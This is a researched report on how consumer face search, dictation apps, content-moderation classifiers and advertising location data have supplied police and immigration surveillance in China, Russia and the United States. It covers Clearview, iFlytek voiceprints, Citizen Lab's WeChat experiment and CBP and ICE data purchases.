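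Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Its researchers had collected the images by searching the web for names, so most did not come from private albums. The "celebrities" included journalists, academics and critics of surveillance. Microsoft also distributed a list of a million names, and Harvey's *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* (2021) describes how researchers at a laboratory run jointly with SenseTime used it to gather about 7 million more images. Megvii, Huawei and China's military National University of Defense Technology also used the dataset. Fortune (2019), citing the Financial Times, adds IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia and Hitachi.

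Microsoft took the dataset down in 2019, after Harvey and the Financial Times investigated it. The company said it did so because "the research challenge is over", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*.

Companies that also sold to police described their use of these photos in their own research papers. It is harder to connect the photos to a particular police system. Gizmodo concluded that it was unclear whether MS-Celeb-1M had played any part in profiling minorities in Xinjiang, or how significant a part. Megvii and SenseTime denied direct knowledge that anyone was using their software for that purpose.

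People whose photos are used to train a face recognition model may become slightly easier for it to identify. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) tested a model trained on a version of MS-Celeb-1M by having it search for people among more than a million other faces. The model identified about 80% of the people who were in its training data and 76% of those who weren't.

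### Clearview AI

Clearview built its gallery from social networks, news sites and other public web pages rather than from a photo app. Its software copies pictures of faces and records where each came from. When a police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, Clearview returns the most similar faces with links to the original pages, which may include a profile with a name on it. Social network users have thus supplied the connection between face and name that police otherwise get from identity documents.

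Facebook, Google and Twitter demanded in 2020 that Clearview stop collecting images from their sites, but by then it had about three billion. The company advertised more than 50 billion in 2025, and Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts the figure at 60 billion, about seven for every person alive.

A gallery this large makes lookalikes a serious problem. If the match threshold allows only one false match in four billion comparisons, roughly the standard in NIST's search tests, a single search of 60 billion images would still return about 15 wrong pictures. Some of these would show the same stranger, and Clearview can set a stricter threshold, but an officer who treats the top result as an identification still takes a considerable risk of naming the wrong person.

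In 2021 BuzzFeed News found that Clearview had offered its app to thousands of police officers and government employees, some of whom used it without training or oversight. Agencies often confirmed that their staff had used it without their superiors' knowledge. Clearview also has a contract with US Army special forces, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*.

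Immigration enforcement has become an important part of the business. In September 2025 the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million. Its stated purposes are to identify victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases, and to identify people who assault officers. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* entry on the contract quotes a broader product description, which covers "identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects" in many kinds of investigation. Searches for people accused of assaulting officers could also include people at protests against immigration raids, since a scuffle may lead to such an accusation.

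Customs and Border Protection has bought a year's access to Clearview AI for "tactical targeting" and "counter-network analysis", according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. Neither phrase limits searches to serious crime. According to a leaked document that 404 Media obtained and Techdirt described in July 2026, ICE officials across the agency had access to face recognition apps and phone location data.

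It is therefore documented that US police and immigration officers search for faces in social media photos. Using such a search to find someone because they held a placard would be repression, but using it to find a man who abuses children is not. The contracts alone can't show how often each happens.

Clearview's strongest defence is that it finds people who are missing from the state's own photo databases. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020 that police in Indiana had used it to solve a shooting within 20 minutes. A bystander had filmed the gunman, who had no driving licence or adult arrest record but appeared in a video on social media. This reach also adds to state power, because governments already had pictures of most adults and Clearview extended the search to many of the rest.

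European regulators regard the gallery as illegal. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. The company says these authorities have no power over it because it has no offices or customers in the European Union. Britain fined it about £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview is still contesting that fine. European data protection law and its British version can apply to a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues its software does not do this. Vlačihová considers the case a test of European enforcement, and one that is going badly so far.

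Clearview has been testing a tool that looks for a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026) describes it as a possible extension of face search into automated background research. An officer could then use a photo of someone to get a list of their friends.

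### FindFace and Moscow's cameras

FindFace caused harm before any police force was involved. Within weeks of its launch in 2016, members of a Russian internet forum were using it to find the VKontakte profiles of women who had appeared in pornography, and sending the pictures to the women's families. NtechLab was already working on street cameras when it closed the public search service in 2018.

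Moscow began testing face recognition on its camera network in 2017, and in January 2020 NtechLab confirmed that its software was running there. The company defends the system by citing arrests of wanted people, and has said it helped police detain more than 180 offenders during the 2018 football World Cup.

There is no evidence that the city received the VKontakte gallery along with NtechLab's software. Police had little need for the gallery because they could load the cameras' watchlist with photos from their own files or the internet, as they appear to have done with Nikolay Glukhin.

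In August 2019 Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police officers monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin's journey on Telegram, a messaging service. A week later they arrested him on the underground. He said they told him face recognition cameras had spotted him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then less than 300 euros, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

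In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on July 4, 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that police had used it, partly because the government did not expressly deny it. They acknowledged that police need modern techniques against crime and did not object to face recognition in general, but they saw no pressing need to use such an intrusive method on a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody.

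This is the clearest case of repression in the history of consumer face search, but NtechLab's part in it is an inference from the company's documented involvement in the network. Moscow has used algorithms from several suppliers, and police arrested Glukhin months before NtechLab's full launch in the city.

The ruling has had little effect in Moscow. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in March 2022, and a Russian law passed that June bars the enforcement of judgments that took effect after its departure. A Reuters investigation in March 2023 reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras with face recognition had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, police also began using the cameras to stop known activists on their way to demonstrations. The European Union put NtechLab on its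 human rights sanctions list in July 2023. Sanctions can cut off the company's money and suppliers abroad, but Moscow already had its software when they were imposed.

### What deleting a model can undo

The FTC's order against Everalbum, which became final in 2021, tried to undo a transfer of user data. It required the company to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face embeddings of users who had not consented to them, and all models and algorithms developed even partly with users' biometric data. Chopra (2021) explained in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the aim was to deprive wrongdoers of technology they had built from unlawfully collected faces. Earlier settlements were weaker in this respect, as JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc* notes. Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both could keep their algorithms.

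The FTC charged Everalbum, which paid no fine, with misleading users about whether they could control face recognition and whether it deleted their photos when they left. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts, and the company kept all their photos until October 2019. The FTC did not charge that training a commercial product on customers' albums was wrong in itself, so a company that had been candid in its privacy policy might have kept its model.

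The order also came too late to do Paravision much harm. A company representative told Biometric Update, in *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*, that its September 2020 model used no data from Ever users and that the order "mirrors the course we had already set". By then the company had already gained most of the commercial benefit of the photos, which had helped it attract investors, enter NIST's tests and win customers. It didn't have to give any of this back, and its engineers kept what they had learned.

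An order to delete a model can leave technical gaps even when the company complies. Paravision's software can run on a customer's own equipment, where copies of an old model may survive until the customer replaces them. A developer can also use an old model to sort new photos by person, or train a new model to imitate the old one's embeddings. There is no evidence that Paravision did either. The order's phrase "in whole or in part", quoted in Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data*, seems broad enough to cover such a successor, but outsiders would struggle to detect one. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report.

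Withdrawing a public dataset is even less effective, because the publisher no longer controls the copies. MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on a file-sharing site in June 2019 and was downloaded 44 times within days, according to Harvey. A research competition that year offered a 25-gigabyte version, and in November Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used the data. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites research which found that papers used MS-Celeb-1M and another withdrawn dataset hundreds of times in the months after the datasets were retracted. Use may eventually fall, as an earlier count found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M, and *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. But neither count includes private code, where a police supplier would probably keep its work.

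Deleting a gallery protects the people in it more than deleting a face recognition model does, because a search can't return a picture that is no longer there. When Facebook ended its tagging system in 2021, it kept the DeepFace software but promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion users, who became harder to find through Facebook. Clearview depends much more heavily on its gallery. Burt reports that the company warned a British deletion order could end its business. Paravision, by contrast, replaced its model and stayed in business.

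Deleting a person's photos from Clearview once would not be enough, since its software would collect them again if they were still online. To keep someone out permanently, Clearview would have to recognise their face in every new batch of pictures, and so would need to keep an embedding of it. Deletion at Clearview would also not remove the names that police have already copied into their own files.

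## How did dictation and voice assistants lead to police voice identification?

The Chinese company iFlytek makes dictation and voice assistant apps for the public and voice identification systems for the police. Both kinds of product need much of the same engineering, so the apps probably made iFlytek a better police supplier. But officers recorded the voices in the police database themselves, and nobody has shown that recordings from the apps were added to it or used to train the software that searches it.

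### What was said and who said it

Speech recognition turns a recording into text, while speaker recognition identifies the speaker. Developers train dictation apps to ignore differences between voices so that a sentence is transcribed the same way whoever says it. Speaker recognition software has to detect those differences and ignore the words.

As with faces, identification is much harder than verification. A phone assistant only has to verify that its owner spoke the wake phrase, whereas police with a recording of an unknown caller have to compare it with every voice in a gallery.

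Police wanted voice identification long before voice assistants existed. According to the survey *Biometrics Recognition Using Deep Learning* (2019), automatic speaker recognition dates to the 1960s, when law enforcement agencies approached Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the main American telephone company, about identifying people who phoned in bomb threats.

### From a recording to a match

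Baidu, the Chinese search company, built a fairly typical system, which Li, Ma and colleagues describe in *Deep Speaker* (2017). The software cuts a recording into very short frames, discards the silent ones and measures the sound energy in 64 frequency bands. A neural network processes these measurements, averages the results over the whole recording and produces an embedding of 512 numbers, often called a voiceprint. Engineers train the network on recordings with a triplet loss, as Google did with photos of faces.

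To enrol someone in the gallery, an operator records them, preferably several times, and the software averages the embeddings:

v = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Here f(x) is the embedding of recording x, and v is the voiceprint stored in the gallery. The software then compares new recordings with v by cosine similarity, as face recognition does with photos. *CBW* (2025) explains that this also works for people whose voices were not in the training data. Police can therefore buy a trained model and enrol anyone they can record.

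Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Baidu's system had an equal error rate of 2.23% with one enrolment recording per person and 1.13% with five.

Voices are harder to identify on telephone calls because phone lines traditionally carry less of the sound than an app records. *Beyond EER* (2026) tested four more recent systems on the same speech at two sampling rates. Their equal error rates were between 2.6% and 4.8% at 16,000 samples per second, and between 6.1% and 29.7% at 8,000, the traditional rate for telephone calls.

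Even the best of these results would be poor for a police search. With a false match rate of 6%, comparing a caller with 70,000 strangers would produce about 4,200 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more true matches. Police can also have an expert listen to the closest candidates, which takes time and introduces human error.

### What a dictation company has and what it lacks

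A dictation company already has software that cleans up audio and measures its frequencies. It also has engineers who understand speech, computers for training large models, and recordings of people with many accents talking into cheap microphones in noisy places. A company starting from scratch in speaker recognition would have to pay for all of this.

A trained dictation model can also be adapted to recognise speakers. *Leveraging ASR Pretrained Conformers for Speaker Verification* (2023) started with part of a speech recognition model that had about 131 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. Adding 4.9 million more, an increase of less than 4%, let it recognise speakers with an equal error rate of 0.45%. Voice assistant models can be adapted in a similar way. *Improving on-device speaker verification using federated learning with privacy* (2020) describes a system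 that checks a speaker's identity with a model first trained to detect the wake phrase.

A police gallery has to connect each voice to a legal identity, and dictation companies normally lack recordings labelled that way. They don't need names for training, because account numbers can serve as rough labels, as they can for selfies. Baidu trained its system on more than 12 million anonymised voice searches from 249,312 speakers.

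Linking a voice recording to a named person may be easier in China than elsewhere, because the authorities require people to register SIM cards under their real names. If an app account is tied to a phone number, officials could in principle trace it to a person. The name would still be an unreliable label for the voice, since relatives borrow each other's phones.

### iFlytek and the Ministry of Public Security

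iFlytek was founded in 1999 and has its headquarters in Anhui, a province in eastern China. Its consumer products include a keyboard app that takes dictation and a voice assistant for Android phones. In 2017 the company put its number of users at 890 million, according to Human Rights Watch, which also credited it with producing 80% of China's speech recognition technology.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, began building a national voice database in 2012 and chose Anhui as a pilot province. By 2015, police there had collected 70,000 voice samples. National police databases, by comparison, held more than one billion faces and 40 million DNA samples. Human Rights Watch pieced together its account of the programme from tenders, police reports, Chinese news articles and iFlytek's website. iFlytek said on the site that it had helped the ministry build the database and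 that the two ran a joint laboratory whose work had "helped solve cases" in provinces and regions including Tibet and Xinjiang.

Police also collected voice samples from people who were not suspected of serious crimes. One station in Anhui took voice samples, fingerprints and blood from migrant workers to keep track of them. Police in the central city of Zhengzhou recorded the voices of Uyghur migrants, and people in Xinjiang had to provide a voice sample to apply for a passport. Singling out Uyghurs is much closer to repression than recording a suspected kidnapper is.

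Anhui police also tried to pick out voices in live phone calls. In February 2017 The Paper, a Chinese news site, reported on a surveillance system that iFlytek and a local telecommunications company had installed. In the case it described, a woman in the city of Huainan was about to transfer money to a scammer when the system recognised the scammer's voice and alerted the police, who cut off the call. The article has since disappeared from the Chinese internet, but a copy still exists abroad.

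The article is reasonable evidence that the pilot existed, but one success story isn't enough to tell how often the system was wrong. An unnamed specialist told Human Rights Watch that such a system could monitor at most 50 lines at once for one voice. Computing has become much cheaper since 2017, so that limit is probably out of date. Catching scammers isn't repression, but Chinese media reports also mentioned "stability maintenance" as a future use. Officials sometimes use that term to justify suppressing peaceful dissent.

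Reuters later checked the police purchases independently. *Risky partner* (Harney, 2019) reported that police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang, had published a procurement notice in May 2016 for 25 machines that collect voiceprints, with an iFlytek subsidiary as the only supplier. Harney could not establish whether the company had delivered the machines. Another 31 documents from 2014 to 2018 named the same subsidiary as a supplier of voiceprint products or services to the ministry and 25 police departments, mostly in Anhui.

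When Reuters contacted these customers, the ministry and eight of the departments confirmed that they had used iFlytek's voiceprint technology. Nine departments could not be reached or referred the request to others who could not be reached, five did not know of such contracts or were unsure, and three declined to comment. An officer in one Anhui county said that suspects had to give a voiceprint when they entered the station's case-processing area. These confirmations make iFlytek's police work among the best-documented links between a consumer technology company and Chinese surveillance.

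### Did the apps' recordings reach the police?

The police collected all the documented voice samples themselves. Harney reports that in May 2018 people in Xinjiang told Maya Wang and a colleague from Human Rights Watch that they had to read aloud, sing or tell a story at a police station while a machine seemed to record them. iFlytek would not tell Reuters whether the machine was its own. Recording people at a station gives police clear speech and a confirmed identity, so they had little reason to build their voice database from dictated text messages.

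It is more plausible that consumer recordings helped to train the software. Human Rights Watch noted that the apps could supply a large speech dataset for training, but found it "unclear" how much personal information iFlytek shared with the ministry. The company's privacy statement allowed it to disclose data at the request of government departments, but no contract, code or admission shows that iFlytek used customers' recordings for police products.

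Such a transfer might leave little trace outside the company. If engineers trained a general speech model on recordings from the apps and then adapted it for the police, the police would receive only software, not customers' recordings. A procurement notice for a voiceprint system would look the same whether or not the company had used those recordings.

Baidu's experiments give a rough idea of how much the recordings would have helped. When Li and colleagues increased the number of speakers in the training data from about 47,000 to 249,000, the equal error rate fell only from 2.23% to 1.83%. Anhui's police had 70,000 voices by 2015, which might have been enough to train a useful model without any consumer data. They would have needed varied recordings of each person, though, because a network may learn to recognise the room rather than the voice if every sample of a voice comes from one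 session in one room.

The Chinese state had other sources of expertise. The electronic engineering department at Tsinghua University, which has a joint laboratory with iFlytek, had long worked on speech and speaker recognition for automated telephone surveillance. The ministry could probably have built a voice database without a successful dictation company, though perhaps later or with less accurate software.

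Other governments have also pursued voice identification. By 2017, Spanish police held more than 3,500 voice samples from people convicted of crimes, and the United States was using speech technology to monitor prison calls. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* that US immigration authorities now want a system that identifies both detainees and the people who call them from outside. It would combine voice recognition with video analysis and detention records.

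### The end of the MIT partnership

In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a five-year research collaboration with iFlytek, announced in MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*. The company helped fund three projects, in health care, speech recognition and more human-like AI. MIT's computer science laboratory defended the arrangement, saying that researchers could publish all the results and that the work had no immediate applications. Harney found no evidence that any of iFlytek's partner universities had intended their work for Xinjiang.

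MIT ended its partnership with iFlytek in February 2020 after a review under stricter guidelines for Chinese funding, according to The Washington Times (2020). The US Commerce Department had added the company to the Entity List the previous October. iFlytek lost some prestige and access to researchers when MIT withdrew, but the voice database is unlikely to have been affected much, because police had been buying the company's voiceprint products since at least 2014, four years before the partnership began.

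iFlytek has neither accepted nor clearly rebutted the allegations. In 2019 it declined to discuss its work with security agencies but told Reuters that "some of the cooperation and content relates to security matters." When an NPR interviewer asked an iFlytek executive in 2024 whether the surveillance allegation was true, he replied that the American government should provide more details, as Delaware Public Media (2024) reported. He also said that his "American friends" had made a mistake.

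### From voices to case files

iFlytek has since moved well beyond voice. China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026) describes its ambition to become a second option for AI developers worldwide, with its own models running on Chinese computing hardware. In China, the company has also sold its language technology to the justice system.

*The party's AI*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), found that 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had adopted iFlytek's Spark language model by October 2024. It describes iFlytek as a major provider of such systems and says the company's technology serves the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. The technology in prisons may not be Spark. In 2017, for example, an iFlytek subsidiary agreed to work with Xinjiang's prison administration on interpreting speech and translating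 judicial documents.

The company also developed Shanghai's 206 System, launched in 2019, which combines case information from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether evidence is complete and advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous they are to society. Two academics with inside access found that decisions about detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing the data or models behind it.

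A newer iFlytek system in Anhui, launched in April 2025, handles cases of theft, intentional injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving. It reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50% to 70%. Ryan and colleagues caution that vendors and officials have reasons to exaggerate, and that some advertised capabilities may be little more than marketing. There is therefore better evidence that these systems are in use than that they perform as claimed.

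None of this shows that dictation recordings trained the court systems. A company that already had expertise in speech and text, as well as police customers, was well placed to sell software for case files. Its consumer apps may have helped pay for that expertise, but police and court contracts could have helped too.

### Languages without a consumer market

For some minority languages, the state has not waited for consumer companies. Of China's 1.4 billion people, about 12 million are Uyghur, 1.7 million are ethnic Korean, and Tibetans and Mongolians number roughly 6 million each, though not all of them speak or read their group's language. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle these languages poorly because companies have little to gain from doing better.

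The government has therefore funded the work itself. In 2019 and 2020, a state translation bureau developed speech recognition and translation software for seven minority languages. In 2023, the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its aims is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which would track topics and sentiment online and issue early warnings. The laboratory also collects material from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, so speakers abroad could come under surveillance too.

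Better language models could also help Tibetan speakers use public services or translate medical leaflets, and officials have presented the earlier speech software as a bridge between cultures. But the Minzu laboratory describes monitoring public opinion as a way to maintain "national stability and ethnic unity". Surveillance is therefore a stated purpose of the research, which did not depend on an earlier consumer product.

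The lack of customers seems to have slowed the state. Chinese companies already sell automated censorship systems for Chinese, but in 2025 they were still advertising for human reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan. The state is also building on language model techniques that commercial developers helped to create. Consumer demand thus appears to affect how soon a government gets a tool and how much it pays, more than whether it gets one.

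Police demand may also fill some of the gap. By 2017 iFlytek was already advertising that it could develop systems for Uyghur and Tibetan, although it is unclear how well they worked.

Voice identification depends less on having customers who speak each language, because the software doesn't need to understand the words. When Li and colleagues tested a model trained only on Mandarin with English speakers, its equal error rate was 5.92%, compared with 3.41% for a model trained on English. A Mandarin model might therefore work on Uyghur voices even if the company has no Uyghur customers, though perhaps with more mistakes. Human Rights Watch called on companies to publish accuracy results for minority languages. Without those results, Uyghurs whose voices are in a police gallery can't know how likely the software is to mistake them for somebody else.

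## What have recommendation feeds, chat apps and advertising data supplied?

Governments have got more out of feed companies' software for recognising what posts contain, and their records of what people do, than out of the algorithms that pick the next video. There is no good evidence that police have taken over those algorithms. In China, the largest internet companies sell content-recognition software to smaller ones, which are legally required to censor their users. In the United States, immigration agencies have bought location records that come from ordinary phone apps.

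### How a feed chooses the next video

A recommender has to guess how someone will respond to a video they haven't seen. A common method gives every user and every video an embedding, as face recognition does with faces. Training adjusts the numbers until users lie close to the videos they responded to. If u is the user's embedding and v the video's, the predicted probability of a response, such as watching to the end, is

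p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u · v + b))

where e is about 2.718 and b is a correction for how popular the video is with everybody. If u · v + b is 0, the probability is 50%. If it is 2, the probability is 88%.

A large app has too many videos to examine each one closely for every user. It first retrieves a few hundred whose embeddings lie near the user's, and a slower model then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each in several ways. The app adds up these predictions using weights the company chooses. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5. A video with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15, while one with a 4% chance of each scores 0.24 and ranks higher. An internal TikTok document that The New York Times reported on in 2021 contained a formula roughly like this, which also counted viewing time.

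The feed company needs more than this formula because nobody has responded to a new video yet. It therefore builds classifiers, which are models that sort text, images and sound into categories, and keeps detailed logs of behaviour to train on. According to Ryan and colleagues, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, has a public website that describes matching likes, shares, follows and watch time with features of the content.

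These components differ in how useful they are to a security agency. A user's embedding is of little use without the embeddings of the videos, and it predicts only taps on a screen. To predict anything else, the agency would need its own examples of what it was looking for. A classifier is much easier to reuse, because engineers can retrain one that finds football clips to find pictures of a banned protest. Logs of behaviour can be useful without any model. For example, an officer can use them to look up where a phone was last night.

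### Censorship as a product

Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post. Companies that don't moderate posts risk fines or the loss of their business licence, as Knockel, Parsons and colleagues note in *We Chat, They Watch* (2020). The rules are vague (they ban content that disrupts "social order and stability", for instance), so companies have reason to remove too much rather than too little. Since March 2022, a regulation has also required recommendation algorithms to "adhere to mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". In practice, this usually means praise for Communist Party policies and national achievements.

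A small company with a discussion forum has the same duty as a large one but can't afford to build its own classifiers. Ryan and colleagues argue that this has created a market for them. Tencent, which owns the chat app WeChat, uses a platform called Tianyu to check text, images, audio and video on its services, and sells it to other internet and media companies. Another Tencent system gives users risk scores and imposes heavier penalties on those who break the rules repeatedly. It can also check nicknames, group chats and announcements in workplace software.

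Baidu's product works in a similar way. Its classifiers estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule, and depending on the result, the software blocks the post, limits its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the classifiers. Customers can run the software on their own servers, which suits state-linked organisations that have to keep data in China. Baidu also reports that it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. These tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but the same channel could carry reports about political posts.

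Ryan and colleagues list ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, as a third seller, but the details they give are about moderation on its own apps. Much of their information about Tencent and Baidu comes from the companies' own descriptions, which may exaggerate, as with iFlytek's court software. The continuing demand for human censors suggests that the products have limits. More than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting and supplying these workers in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research cited in the report.

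Smaller companies have also joined the market. Eefung, founded in Changsha in 2010, sells government and corporate clients software that tracks public opinion on social networks and issues early warnings. It set up a research centre with the military's National University of Defense Technology.

Platforms can also use recommendation algorithms to censor. A platform can leave a post online but rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it, which is harder for the author to notice than a deletion. It can also rank approved material higher. In 2023, WeChat changed the algorithm behind its short videos to favour what regulators called "wholesome" and "positive" content. A state can tell a company what to promote without taking over the algorithm.

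Whether all this counts as repurposing is debatable. Every large feed needs classifiers against spam and pornography, and the political ones build on the same engineering. But companies developed the political classifiers because the state demanded them, so this is more a case of companies learning to meet a legal duty cheaply than of consumer technology drifting into state use. China censored the internet with keyword lists and human reviewers long before these products existed. The newer software has mainly made censorship faster and extended it to images and video. Deleting a post isn't repression in the sense of punishing a person, but suspending an account or reporting its owner to the police for peaceful dissent would be.

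### Files that foreigners sent on WeChat

WeChat censors accounts opened with a mainland Chinese phone number, but earlier research had found no sign that it censored other accounts. Knockel and colleagues at the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, investigated whether the company still examined what foreign users sent each other. Surveillance is hard to detect when every message arrives, so they looked for its effects on Chinese accounts.

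Their method relied on hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. Changing a file even slightly produces a different hash. WeChat keeps an index of the hashes of banned files and can block a listed file immediately, but analysing a new file's contents takes longer. A document with banned words therefore got through the first time, after which WeChat added its hash to the index and blocked further copies.

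The researchers set up one group chat with three accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers, and a second with two Canadian accounts and one Chinese account. They wrote a document containing the name of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and added random characters so that its hash was new to WeChat. They sent it to the all-Canadian group first and then to the mixed group. If the Chinese account didn't receive it, WeChat must have analysed the document when it was only in the all-Canadian group.

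They repeated the test with a cartoon commemorating Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Because WeChat could sometimes recognise a banned image at once, this time they had to compare how often it blocked the image with and without the first step.

| What the Chinese account should have received | Blocked after the Canadian group had exchanged a banned file | Blocked without that step |
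|---|---|---|
| Document about Falun Gong | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| Cartoon of Liu Xiaobo | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless picture with the same hash as a banned one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A gap as large as the one for the cartoon would have had a probability of only 0.00078 if the exchange between Canadian accounts had made no difference. The test in the last row is stronger evidence. WeChat used MD5, an old hash function with a known weakness that lets people construct two different images with the same hash. The researchers sent the banned image to the Canadian group and, a minute later, a harmless image with the same hash to the mixed group. WeChat blocked the harmless image every time, and the only plausible reason is that it had added the hash to its list because of the Canadian conversation.

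When the researchers recalled a document immediately after sending it, its hash stayed in the index in all ten attempts, five of which used an account registered to a Belgian number.

Foreign users were thus helping to censor Chinese ones without knowing it. No contract or admission confirms this, but an experiment with such clear controls is at least as good as evidence. The tests show that WeChat added the files to a blocklist, not that a neural network learned from them, as Knockel and colleagues' use of the word "train" could suggest. The researchers couldn't tell whether the blocklist recorded who had sent a file, and they found no censorship between foreign accounts. The tests ran from November 2019 to January 2020, so they don't show whether WeChat still does this. Tencent's answers to the researchers' requests for their own data didn't clear the matter up.

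### From a weather app to an immigration officer

Advertising has given US agencies a much more direct view of individuals. Suppose someone outside a church opens a free weather app that has permission to use the phone's location. Within a fraction of a second, the app offers its empty ad space for sale in an automated auction called real-time bidding.

The app's advertising software sends out a description of the phone so that advertisers can decide what the ad space is worth. This can include the type of device, its internet address and its location, sometimes to within a few metres. It usually also includes an advertising ID, a code that Apple's or Google's software assigns to the phone. The auction passes the description to many potential buyers. As Lit explains in *Reassessing where real-time bidding fits into the risk landscape*, every participant receives the data, including those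 that don't win.

A data broker can collect locations from advertising auctions without showing anybody an advertisement. The FTC (2024) accused the broker Mobilewalla of collecting and keeping sensitive location data, often without people's consent. The case drew attention to data from advertising exchanges. Such data can reveal visits to clinics, churches, trade unions and military sites. Some apps also send locations directly to brokers.

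The broker then sorts the records by advertising ID, which turns scattered points into a history of one phone's movements. EPIC's *CBP’s Privacy Impact Assessment on Commercial Telemetry Data* describes how a product called Locate X does this. The histories can cover months or years. The records don't need to contain names, because the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another is usually easy to identify.

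In the last step, a software company sells agencies a tool for searching the histories. An officer can look up which phones were near the church that morning and where else they have been.

Martin Gundersen, a journalist at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, traced a similar route for his own phone's location data in 2020. He used his rights under European data protection law to follow the records from apps through several brokers to Venntel, an American company that sold such data to US immigration agencies.

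An internal document about a pilot project from 2019 to 2021 has since confirmed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, obtained location data through advertising. Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, reported that the agency had bought data from the advertising system, which often draws on games, dating services and fitness trackers. According to the digital rights group EFF, CBP acknowledged that some of the locations are "recorded when an advertisement is served". Under DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2022) for an advertising-ID pilot, once the pilot ended, CBP would keep the data it had collected until it worked out how long it should keep them.

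CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gives a longer period. It stated that a small number of CBP staff had searched commercial location data between December 2018 and September 2023, and that CBP no longer collected the data (DHS, 2024). EFF lists CBP among the agencies that kept buying such data after the pilot. Both statements can be true if CBP continued until 2023 and then stopped.

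The evidence is clearer for the immigration agency ICE, which also uses Clearview's face search. In September 2025, it bought two products from the company Penlink. Tangles monitors social media and can try to identify faces in pictures, and Webloc searches phone locations. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026) puts the price at $2 million and notes that ICE can search both without a warrant. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* reports that Webloc receives billions of data points a day from hundreds of millions of phones. ICE had previously said it had stopped using such data.

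Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes Webloc as a surveillance system based on advertising data, and reports that 72 members of Congress called for an investigation in March 2026. Guerrero (2026), in *DHS Is Buying Access to Real-Time Location Data*, found that the purchases continued, with a further Penlink contract starting on April 1, worth $2.9 million at first and possibly $8.3 million in total. It covers PLX, a system that intercepts and analyses live calls, texts and internet activity. PLX's interception doesn't depend on advertising, so the contract shows that ICE's parent department is expanding its surveillance but isn't another example of repurposed consumer data.

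US authorities could track phones before they bought advertising data, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2018 they have generally needed a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. Buying location data from the advertising market lets them avoid seeking a warrant. It also lets officers start with a place and look for people who were there, without having a suspect. The data miss people who refuse apps access to their location, and some recorded positions are only rough estimates.

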